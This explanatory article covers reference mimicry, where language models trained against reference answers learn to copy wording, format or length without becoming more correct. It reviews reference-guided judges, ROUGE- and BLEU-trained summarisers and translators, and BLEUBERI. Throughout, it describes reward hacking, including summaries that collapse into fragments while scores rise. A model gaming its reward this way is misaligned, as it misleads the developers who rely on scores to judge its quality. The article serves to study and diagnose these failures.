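# Reference mimicry: when training against a reference answer teaches a language model to copy instead of being correct

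## What a reference-guided reward is and what counts as copying

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after its initial training. The model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A simple program can grade code or arithmetic. Explanations and summaries are harder to check, so developers often use a second language model as the judge and give it a reference answer to the same question, written by a person or a stronger model. The judge should use the reference to tell whether the new answer is right, but it may also give credit for sounding like the reference. Training on those scores may then lead to reference mimicry, in which the model picks up the reference's phrasing, layout and length while its answers become no more correct.

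### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy answers every prompt several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and each answer is called a rollout. The scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward. An update then changes the policy's weights to make the words of higher-reward rollouts slightly more probable and those of lower-reward rollouts slightly less probable. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, sampled 8 rollouts per prompt and trained for 400 steps. The longest run in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, lasted 2,300 steps.

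Many current runs update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward only with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt, called its group. A rollout becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The size of the change depends on the distance from the average, known as the advantage. When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group, and the Olmo 3 developers discarded such groups.

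Over many steps, the policy can drift far from the model it started as. A KL penalty discourages this drift by penalizing differences between the policy's word probabilities and those of an unchanged copy of the starting model. (Papers call this copy the "reference model", but it is unrelated to reference answers.) The penalty is optional, and Bi and colleagues and the Olmo 3 developers both removed it to let the policy change more.

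The policy never sees the reference answers in this loop and can learn about them only through the scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of better and worse answers, without scoring new rollouts during training. A judge can still use references to decide which answer in a pair is better.

### Why judges get references, and who trains with them

Without a reference, a judge has to know the answer already or work it out, and it often does neither. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with an ordinary prompt, but in only 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

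Much stronger judges have the same weakness on questions they cannot solve themselves. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell research, where a database supplied the true values. They measured agreement with the truth by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.982 when the judge had the answer key and 0.557 when it had only the question and the answer being graded. Adding passages from the literature raised kappa only to 0.576.

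These questions have one right answer. When many answers are acceptable, a reference can make the judge worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Judges given a correct reference summary without the article did no better than judges given no source material (balanced accuracy 0.552 against 0.565, where 0.5 is chance). When judges also had the article, the reference removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. A good summary can include different details from the reference, so a difference between them is weak evidence of an error. This matters for copying because developers most need a model as judge on open-ended tasks.

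Reference-guided judges are now an ordinary part of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's open models, describes a late stage of reinforcement learning that covers more than 20 kinds of task with three kinds of reward: rules, a reward model that works without references, and scores from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compares each response with a reference answer. The reason given for using a judge with a reference is flexibility, since it can accept a correct answer that a rule would reject for its unexpected form. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained to decide whether a free-form response matches the expected answer.

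For chat tasks with a known answer, the Olmo 3 developers had Qwen3 32B compare each response with a reference and score it from 0 to 1. Some references came from exam answers by subject experts, and others from an older fine-tuning set that GPT-4.1 had rewritten. Before the judge scored any rollouts, the developers filtered the rewritten set by how much a small model's trial answers overlapped with the references. They dropped prompts with an average F1 score below 0.1 or above 0.8.

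### What the scorer can reward

Suppose a model is asked what an $80 coat costs after a shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. The reference answer is "The coat now costs $75. The rise takes it from $80 to $100, and the cut then removes 25% of $100, which is $25."

Overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE reward shared wording by counting the word sequences an answer has in common with a reference. If the reference contains "The coat now costs", an answer with the same phrase gets some credit even if the number that follows is wrong.

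A reference-guided reward can score similar meaning instead of similar wording. In *GLM-4-Voice* (2024), a paper on a spoken chatbot, the judge is told to accept any answer that contains the same meaning as at least one of the references, and to ignore format and tone. The paper used this prompt for evaluation, but the same instruction could define a reward. In practice, a reward can easily mix meaning with wording. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt named RefMatch, in which the judge is told to pick whichever of two outputs is closer to the reference in both substance and style.

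A narrower scorer checks only whether the final answer, here $75, matches the reference, and ignores the explanation. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses three methods to do this. It scores one group of datasets by exact string match and another with a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. For the rest, a small Llama model is given the question, the true answer and the policy's answer, and outputs yes or no. The reward in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) is also all or nothing. A judge compares the response with a "gold target", and the judge's instructions include examples of acceptable answers worded quite differently from the target.

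The remaining option is to have the judge decide whether the answer is at least as good as the reference, even if it takes a different approach. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a reward prompt of this kind, which gives the judge the reference as extra context but still tells it to evaluate the whole response.

A writer can mix these targets in a single prompt without quite meaning to. RefEval, the main prompt that Shi and colleagues recommend, has the judge decide which output better follows the instruction, which is a question of quality. It also has the judge compare how closely each output matches the reference and discourage content that goes beyond the reference. Under that rule, adding a true remark about the coat ("so you save $5 on the original price") might count against a policy.

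### Reference mimicry, defined and tested

Reward hacking is the general term for raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an example. When the training judge was a model that did not reason before scoring, the policy's rewards from that judge kept rising while its scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge began to fall.

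Reference mimicry is a rise in reward that comes from resembling the reference answers in wording, structure or length, without a matching rise in correctness. To establish it, researchers need an independent correctness check, such as exact match or human marking, that plays no part in the reward. They also need some evidence that resemblance caused the rise, since a policy can exploit a judge's errors in ways that have nothing to do with the reference.

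Mimicry is defined as a change over the course of training, so no single answer can amount to it, but single answers do show which scorers would encourage it. The table below gives four answers to the coat problem. In the last row, the dataset's reference is faulty: "The coat now costs $80. The rise and the cut are both 25%, so they cancel out."

| Answer from the policy | Correct? | Words shared with its reference | Same final answer as its reference? |
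|---|---|---|---|
| "Seventy-five dollars, because a quarter off one hundred is more than the quarter of eighty that went on." | Yes | 3 of 18 | Yes |
| "The coat now costs $80. The rise takes it from $80 to $100, and the cut then removes 25% of $80, which is $20." | No | 21 of 24 | No |
| "The coat now costs $75. The price goes up a quarter to $100, and a quarter of $100 then comes off, which is $25." | Yes | 15 of 24 | Yes |
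| "It costs $80 again, because the two changes are equal and opposite." | No | 5 of 12 | Yes |

A correct answer that is worded differently from the reference deserves full reward. A scorer that marks it down pushes the policy towards the reference's phrasing, even if it never rewards an error. Judges make this mistake. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, the judge agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time but wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers they had accepted, mostly when the official answer was short and the model's answer gave more specific detail. Nobody trained a policy on that judge, but if somebody did, short answers would be less likely to be wrongly rejected.

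A wrong answer in the reference's words is the clearest case of copying. If such answers earn increasing reward during training while the share of correct answers stays the same, the policy is engaged in reference mimicry. Some judges would accept these answers more readily than others. Han and colleagues found that, with the answer key in the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of wrong answers, Qwen3-14B 10.3% and Qwen3-8B 17.0%. Those rates cover all wrong answers, whether or not they echoed the key. They also come from a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training would produce more of the kinds of wrong answer the judge accepted.

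The third answer is correct and follows the reference's format, with the price first, then the two steps in one sentence, and the same length of 24 words. But suppose the policy gets 60% of such questions right both before and after training, and its reward has gone up because all its answers now have this format. That is mimicry too, but a reader who looks only at good samples from the trained model will miss it because many of the answers have nothing wrong with them.

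The fourth answer is wrong because the reference is wrong. It gives the same price as the reference but shares little of its wording, so the error comes from the data and the case falls outside the definition. It can still mislead anyone checking a run, because a correctness check built on the same references would count the answer as right.

Some judges won't reward an answer for copying a wrong reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked thirteen judges to grade by the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The paper treats such rejections as failures, which they are for a judge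 whose job is to apply the reference. They may help the policy, since it isn't rewarded for copying a wrong answer, but they aren't a reliable safeguard because the judge's own beliefs can also be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question themselves and use that answer as the reference. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its grading got worse, and it could penalise correct answers.

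### When resemblance is the point

Some resemblance to the reference is part of the task. If a user asks for a table with certain columns, or a company wants every reply in its house style, an answer in the wrong form is worse, so it is useful for the policy to learn that form. Mimicry is a problem when the policy copies features the task doesn't require. It helps to decide before training which features are required, and to score them separately where a rule can do it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes separate rule-based rewards for format.

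A developer who only wants the policy to write like the references can use supervised fine-tuning, which more directly trains it to copy by raising the probability of each reference's words. The policy's quality then depends on the quality of what it copies. The Olmo 3 developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model further on responses from the larger Qwen3 32B, and its average over ten benchmarks dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. They then used the same responses as the preferred half of DPO pairs, with responses from a much weaker model as the other half, and the average rose to 72.9. They guess that the Qwen responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from, so it had nothing left to gain by imitating them. Neither run used a reference-guided judge.

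Under a reference-guided reward, the policy generates its own answers and learns to copy the references only to the extent that copying raises its score, so it can in principle end up better than its references. Many projects first fine-tune a model on references and then train it with a reference-guided reward. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on references from DeepSeek-V3 and then ran DPO, with each model judging its own outputs against those references. A model trained this way will resemble the references to some extent whatever the judge rewarded, so a test for mimicry must use the fine-tuned model as its baseline and count only the resemblance that the later stage added.

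## What training on ROUGE and BLEU did to summaries and translations

Researchers rewarded models for resembling reference answers long before language models were good enough to act as judges. From about 2015 to 2020, many used an overlap metric as the reward, usually ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations. Most of the policies were small networks built for one task, so their results don't necessarily predict how modern language models will behave. BLEUBERI later trained a modern language model on BLEU, with much better results. The older experiments are still useful because the reward was a known formula and several groups paid people to read what the trained models wrote.

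### How the two metrics score an answer

Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 as a cheap way to evaluate translation systems. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. (A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it.) BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP:

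BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the answer has at least as many words as the reference. When the answer is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the answer and r is the number in the reference. Without this penalty, a system could score well by writing only the few words that were very likely to match the reference.

ROUGE, which Lin introduced in 2004, is a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed:

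P = LCS / c, R = LCS / r, ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision and R is recall. Some researchers use the recall alone.

If the reference is "The coat now costs $75", the wrong answer "The coat now costs $80" scores 0.67 on BLEU and 0.80 on ROUGE-L. If each price counts as one word, the reference contains four of the answer's five words, three of its four word pairs, two of its three three-word runs and one of its two four-word runs. These fractions multiply to 1/5, and BLEU is the fourth root of that, with no penalty because the lengths are equal. For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is "The coat now costs", so precision and recall are both 4/5. The table adds two other answers.

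| Answer | Correct? | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | BP | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The coat now costs $80" | No | 4/5, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "The coat now costs" | Unfinished | 4/4, 3/3, 2/2, 1/1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| "It is $75 now" | Yes | 2/4, 0/3, 0/2, 0/1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.22 |

The only correct answer scores lowest on both metrics, and the sentence that stops before the price scores highest. These scoring errors partly cancel out when a metric compares whole systems over thousands of sentences, as it was designed to do, but a reward has to score one answer at a time.

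### Why researchers trained on them

Researchers usually trained summarisers and translators with likelihood training, the same method as supervised fine-tuning. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons to go beyond it. First, the model always continues from the reference's words during training but from its own words in use, so one early mistake can put it in a situation it never met in training and lead to more mistakes. They called this exposure bias. Second, researchers trained models to predict single words but judged them on BLEU or ROUGE scores for whole outputs.

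Reinforcement learning addresses both problems, since the policy writes its own text in training and the reward can be any score, including one with no usable gradient. But a policy that starts by writing random words almost never earns a reward. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with likelihood training, then handed over the last two or three words of each sequence to reinforcement learning, then a few more, until it covered the whole sequence. Compared with likelihood training alone, this raised ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. (Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.)

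The gains were measured with the same metrics used for training. The headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored only 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for likelihood training and 9.32 for a model trained on BLEU. Training on ROUGE-2 thus lowered BLEU, even though both metrics measure overlap with the same references. A likely cause is that this version of ROUGE-2 measured only recall, so it did not penalize extra words, whereas BLEU is based on precision.

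Most of the later summarisation work used a simpler method that Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, had devised. For each input, the policy produces two outputs. One is a rollout and the other is the greedy output, which takes the most probable word at every step, as the finished system would. The metric scores both against the reference, and training minimises this loss:

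L = (r(greedy) − r(rollout)) × log p(rollout)

Here r is the reward and p is the probability that the policy assigns to the rollout. Suppose the greedy output scores 0.40 and the rollout 0.50. The bracket is then −0.10, so lowering the loss makes the rollout more probable. If the rollout had scored 0.30, lowering the loss would make it less probable. The greedy output's score serves as the baseline, as the group's average score does in GRPO. Every word of the rollout gets the same weight, whether or not it contributed to the score. Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr, an overlap metric for captions, and raised the best result on a public captioning benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7.

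### Summaries trained on ROUGE-L

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, applied the self-critical method to news summarization. Their main dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs about 287,000 training articles with short summaries from the news sites. They continued training their best likelihood-trained model with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 test articles, five raters who did not know which model had written each summary scored it from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

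| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst summaries. The most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences at the end. The paper gives one example, a summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The summary begins well, with a sentence copied almost unchanged from the article, but ends "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps.", followed by stray full stops and the words "In" and "And". It had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's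 summary of the same article.

Some of this summary's score came from words it shares with the reference. The summary has Button out-qualifying and finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg. This is false, because Button never started and the driver who had beaten Rosberg was Hamilton. The reference makes the true statement about Hamilton in nearly the same words, so the false one matches eight of them in order. The stray words "race" and "in" also raise the score, because the reference later uses them in the same order, which lengthens the common subsequence. Other fragments, such as the 2,000 laps, match nothing and lower precision. Training may not have removed them because the self-critical loss gives every word of a rollout the same weight, so rewarding a good opening also reinforces a bad ending.

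Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. A reward based on recall alone would explain the length, but they do not say which version they used as the reward, and the scores they report combine recall with precision.

Their remedy was to keep some likelihood training in the mix:

L_mixed = γ × L_reward + (1 − γ) × L_likelihood, with γ = 0.9984

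The small weight on the likelihood loss does not show how much each loss influenced training, because γ also corrects for their different sizes. The losses were mixed because ROUGE checks only for matching words, while the likelihood loss trains the policy as a language model, which assigns low probability to broken sentences. The mixture lost 1.29 of the 2.86 ROUGE-1 points that the reward had added, but readability rose to 7.04 and relevance to 7.45, both better than with likelihood training alone. Some training on ROUGE-L therefore helped readers when it was combined with a loss that kept the sentences intact.

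*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) reports an even larger loss of readability after training a different network on the same dataset with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L rose from 37.44 to 41.60, but ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles, and average readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14, while relevance fell only from 5.82 to 5.48. The summaries tended to start sensibly and become nonsensical as they got longer.

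Scialom and colleagues write that all their reinforcement runs included the likelihood loss, so including it may not be enough to prevent the collapse. But they don't give the value of γ for the ROUGE run, so the result doesn't show whether the weighting that Paulus and colleagues used would have prevented it. Another run combined ROUGE-L with two scores for how well a question-answering model could answer questions about the article from the summary alone. Readability was then 6.96, close to where it started, and relevance rose to 6.21. The likelihood loss had a weight of 0.5 in that run, so the improvement may be partly due to the heavier weight on likelihood training, and not only to the better reward.

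### ROUGE as a judge of single summaries

These failures could have come from the training method, the metric, or both. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao et al., 2019) examined the metrics alone, without training a policy. It compared their scores with human ratings that other researchers had collected for 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Earlier work had found that ROUGE ranks summarisation systems reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles. But for single summaries, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the human ratings was only 0.274, where 1 would be perfect agreement. BLEU, with n-grams of up to four words, did about as well, at 0.311.

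They also checked whether the metrics could identify good summaries, defined as those that had a high average rating and were among the best two of the five for their article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L marked as good, 39% were good according to the human ratings, and ROUGE-L missed more than half of the summaries that people rated as good. This is a serious weakness in a reward, because reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whatever scores highest.

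Böhm and colleagues then trained a summariser twice, once with its original ROUGE-based reward and once with a reward model fitted to the human ratings, which needed no reference. Reinforcement learning only trained the system to choose sentences from the article. A separate network, trained beforehand, rephrased them, so neither reward could teach the system to write fragments. Three people still preferred the summaries from the learned reward, with an average score of 2.20 against 1.75 over 20 articles, although the ROUGE-trained version scored a point higher on ROUGE-L. Six of the ROUGE-trained version's 20 summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of those from the learned reward.

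In a separate comparison of three systems that only extract sentences, people rated the two trained on ROUGE below the one trained on the learned reward, and the system with the highest ROUGE scores got the lowest ratings. Its summaries averaged 94.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 84 for the other two systems. Böhm and colleagues think the extra length explains the higher ROUGE scores, since other research had found that ROUGE favours longer summaries in this range. Their samples of 20 and 30 articles are small, but the differences in ratings were statistically significant.

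*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), showed that optimising for ROUGE can produce worse summaries even when the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers sampled N summaries of a Reddit post from a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and asked people whether they preferred it to the human-written reference. Raising N, which they did up to 2,048, selects more strongly for ROUGE. This improved the summaries a little at first, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with reward models fitted to human preferences, and it then declined faster.

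ROUGE also became less useful as the models improved. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their likelihood-trained models, ROUGE matched the human preference about 57% of the time. For pairs from their best policy, which was trained on human feedback, it matched about 50% of the time, no better than chance. People preferred that policy's summaries to the references, and once a model's summaries are better than the references, making them more similar to the references no longer improves them.

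The CNN/Daily Mail references were themselves a doubtful training target. Stiennon and colleagues' raters scored them lower than the first three sentences of the article (5.54 against 6.23 on a seven-point scale). The researchers then examined 20 cases where raters had strongly preferred the three sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The sites had written the references as highlights for people who could already see the headline. But Scialom and colleagues' raters scored the references above every model for both readability and relevance.

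### Translations trained on BLEU

In translation, the same kind of training did much less damage and often had little effect. The largest early test is in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which describes the network Google built to replace its phrase-based translator. BLEU is unreliable on single sentences because a translation with no four-word match can score zero, so the developers used a substitute named GLEU. It pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two. In the coat example, the wrong price and the unfinished sentence would both get 0.71, and the correct paraphrase 0.14. From each translation's reward, the developers subtracted the average reward of 15 sampled translations of the same sentence, much as GRPO does. They also kept a likelihood term in the loss throughout, a year before Paulus and colleagues.

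For English to French, reinforcement learning raised a single model's BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92, and that of eight models working together from 40.35 to 41.16. For English to German, a single model's score fell from 24.67 to 24.60. The developers asked people to rate 500 of the French translations from 0 to 6. The eight models averaged 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translators. The paper gives three possible reasons why the ratings did not improve: the sample was small, a rise of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight to notice, or BLEU may not match what readers value. Because of these doubts, the developers did not use reinforcement learning in their experiments on Google's production data.

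The gains from this training were typically small. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), training on sentence-level BLEU added 0.1 to 0.9 BLEU in four language pairs and changed the translations less than training on the learned metric BLEURT did. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) also found a modest improvement, if any, over likelihood training.

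Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that even these gains had little to do with the reward. After likelihood training, a translation model usually puts most of its probability on a few words at each step, so its rollouts consist almost entirely of words that were already likely. BLEU is never negative, so unless the training subtracts a baseline, every sampled word becomes somewhat more probable. The most likely words therefore become even more likely, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. They demonstrated it in a simulation where every word earned a constant reward of 1, so there was nothing to learn, yet the top ten words still tended to gain probability.

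They also simulated how long training would take to make the right word the model's first choice when it started lower. Within 100,000 steps, the word reached first place only if it had started second. If it started below fourth place, it had hardly risen after a million steps. In a real German-to-English system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word was outside its top three about half the time. Training that system on BLEU raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. If this account is right, a BLEU reward could not have taught a translation model much of its references' phrasing, because it could only reinforce what the model was already close to writing.

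Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the earlier experiments had left the model little to learn because they rewarded it on the same kind of data it had already trained on. They repeated that setting with subtitles of recorded talks and also found small gains, at most about half a BLEU point. Then they took a translation model trained on a different collection, which started at 20.35 BLEU, and rewarded it for matching the talk translations.

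| Training on the talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, comparing five rollouts per sentence | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the references themselves | 29.38 |

The constant reward made the model more peaked without improving its translations, so peakiness cannot explain the gains in the other rows. Subtracting an average from the reward mattered a great deal because it gives below-average rollouts a negative weight, which lets the policy move away from them. Current methods such as GRPO also subtract an average. The limits that Choshen and colleagues found therefore apply to a well-trained model on familiar data, but they don't prevent a modern run from learning whatever its reward favours. The policy in this experiment was never given a reference translation,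 yet training on the score alone closed about three-quarters of the gap to a model trained directly on the references.

### Copying the reference, or collecting matches

Most of the evidence is against reading the ROUGE results as early cases of reference mimicry. A policy that had learned to copy its references would write like them, but Scialom and colleagues' raters gave the human references 7.27 for readability and the ROUGE-trained policy 2.14. Copying phrases would also have raised both ROUGE-L and ROUGE-2. In that experiment ROUGE-L rose while ROUGE-2 fell, which means that the policy's summaries shared more words with the references in the same order but fewer pairs of neighbouring words.

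The policy could also have matched the references' words without learning how the references were written. Paulus and colleagues note that the CNN/Daily Mail summaries are worded much like their articles, so a policy that sees only the article can match them by copying pieces of it. The summary about Button does this from its first sentence. The policy did not learn the references' length. The references averaged 53 tokens after Paulus and colleagues cut them off at 100, while the summaries from the policy trained on ROUGE-2 nearly always ran to the limit. The redundant sentences that Böhm and colleagues found came from a system that could only choose whole sentences, and they also look like a way to collect more matches.

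The success of the mixed loss also suggests that the summaries' problem was not too close a resemblance to the references. Likelihood training teaches imitation more directly than a ROUGE reward does, so if resemblance had been the problem, adding a likelihood loss should have made the summaries worse. Instead, it made them readable. The broken summaries are a clear case of reward hacking, but calling them reference mimicry would stretch the term, since they had become less like the references in almost everything except the word counts.

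Stiennon and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing resemblance itself. They selected among whole summaries from a fluent model, so a high ROUGE score was more likely to reflect real similarity to the reference. Selecting for higher scores soon stopped helping. But the experiment didn't train a policy, and it measured human preference, which covers more than correctness.

Among the trained models, Google's translator best fits the definition of mimicry, because training made its output share more word sequences with the references, but readers saw no improvement. The effect is too small to be sure of, for reasons the developers gave. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's gain of 6.7 BLEU is large enough, but they measured it with the same metric they used as the reward. Some of the gain may come from better translation and some from matching the phrasing of subtitled talks, and BLEU cannot distinguish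 between them.

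## Why BLEU worked better as a reward for a modern language model

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained modern language models with the overlap metric BLEU as the reward and got answers about as good as those from a model trained with a reward model. This is the best evidence that an overlap reward need not produce broken text like the summaries of Paulus and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about copying, because *BLEUBERI* did not measure how much closer training brought the answers to the references.

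### Agreement with human preferences

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked whether BLEU favours the answers that people prefer. They used 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots, and left out ties. The site has no reference answers, so they had other language models write some. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU favoured the user's choice in just over 72% of pairs, and with five references in 74.2%. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the user 65.1% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters managed 76.7%. (For a larger one, with 27 billion, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results.)

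One of their examples suggests why BLEU did so well. A user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score had the same two language headings as the reference and the same figure, 6.1 billion. BLEU rewarded the format and the fact together, so a policy could learn either one.

In a larger set of 18,219 pairs, BLEU did best on writing and code and poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues think this is because the same mathematical result can be written in many ways. BLEU can also give a wrong answer a high score, as the coat problem showed.

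### The training runs

The training prompts came from Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions with answers. Chang and colleagues sampled 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, with references of at most 512 tokens. People had written 45% of the references and language models the rest. The researchers then kept the 5,000 "hardest" prompts, where the starting model's answer had the lowest BLEU score, and trained on them for one epoch with GRPO. Training took 1,250 steps, with four prompts per step and eight rollouts of at most 512 tokens per prompt.

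They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, though Llama needed some fine-tuning before it could handle chat prompts. GPT-4.1 mini judged their responses to four sets of chat prompts. The table gives the average scores, out of 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
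| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards did not meaningfully improve Qwen2.5-7B, so the gain from BLEU did not come from GRPO alone. BLEU nearly matched the reward model on the larger Qwen model. It fell further behind on the smaller one and was slightly ahead on Llama.

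Chang and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5-7B versions for factual accuracy with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. The score combines the number of supported claims with their share of all claims in the answer. The BLEU-trained model scored 89.0 on LongFact and 54.2 on AskHistorians, compared with 87.0 and 50.5 for the model trained with the reward model. On FreshQA the two scored about the same, at 60.5 and 60.7. The fine-tuned model scored lower than the BLEU-trained one on all three.

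VeriScore measures whether claims have support, so a wrong answer can still earn credit. One question asked the age of the world's oldest verified living person. The BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, who died in 2022, and said that Tanaka was still alive in October 2023. VeriScore rejected the claim about October 2023 but accepted that Tanaka was the oldest living person. It also credited true statements, such as that Tanaka had lived through two world wars. The paper gives no VeriScore result for the starting model, so the test can rank the training methods but cannot show that BLEU made the model more accurate.

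Two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, each compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which came from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B and which from the version trained with the reward model. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5%, and preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where neither chose a tie. The comparison makes a collapse in quality very unlikely, but it is too small to establish that the two rewards are equally good.

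### Signs of copying in the answers

After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% that way, though the starting models rarely did. They probably didn't copy the phrase from the references, because it occurs in under 1% of them. Qwen models trained with the reward model also picked up an opener, "Sure!", which began 35.2% and 70.6% of their answers, while Llama acquired neither phrase. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in Qwen. GRPO reinforces the opener along with the rest of a good rollout, so this could happen if rollouts that opened with "Certainly!" more often did what the user asked. A new stock phrase is therefore evidence of copying only if it is also common in the references.

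Better evidence about copying comes from fine-tuning, which beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models when Chang and colleagues ran it for as many steps as GRPO. So a policy that learned to write like these references would have scored well on the benchmarks. The benchmark scores can't show whether a policy learned to answer better or learned its references' style, especially when the judge may favor that style.

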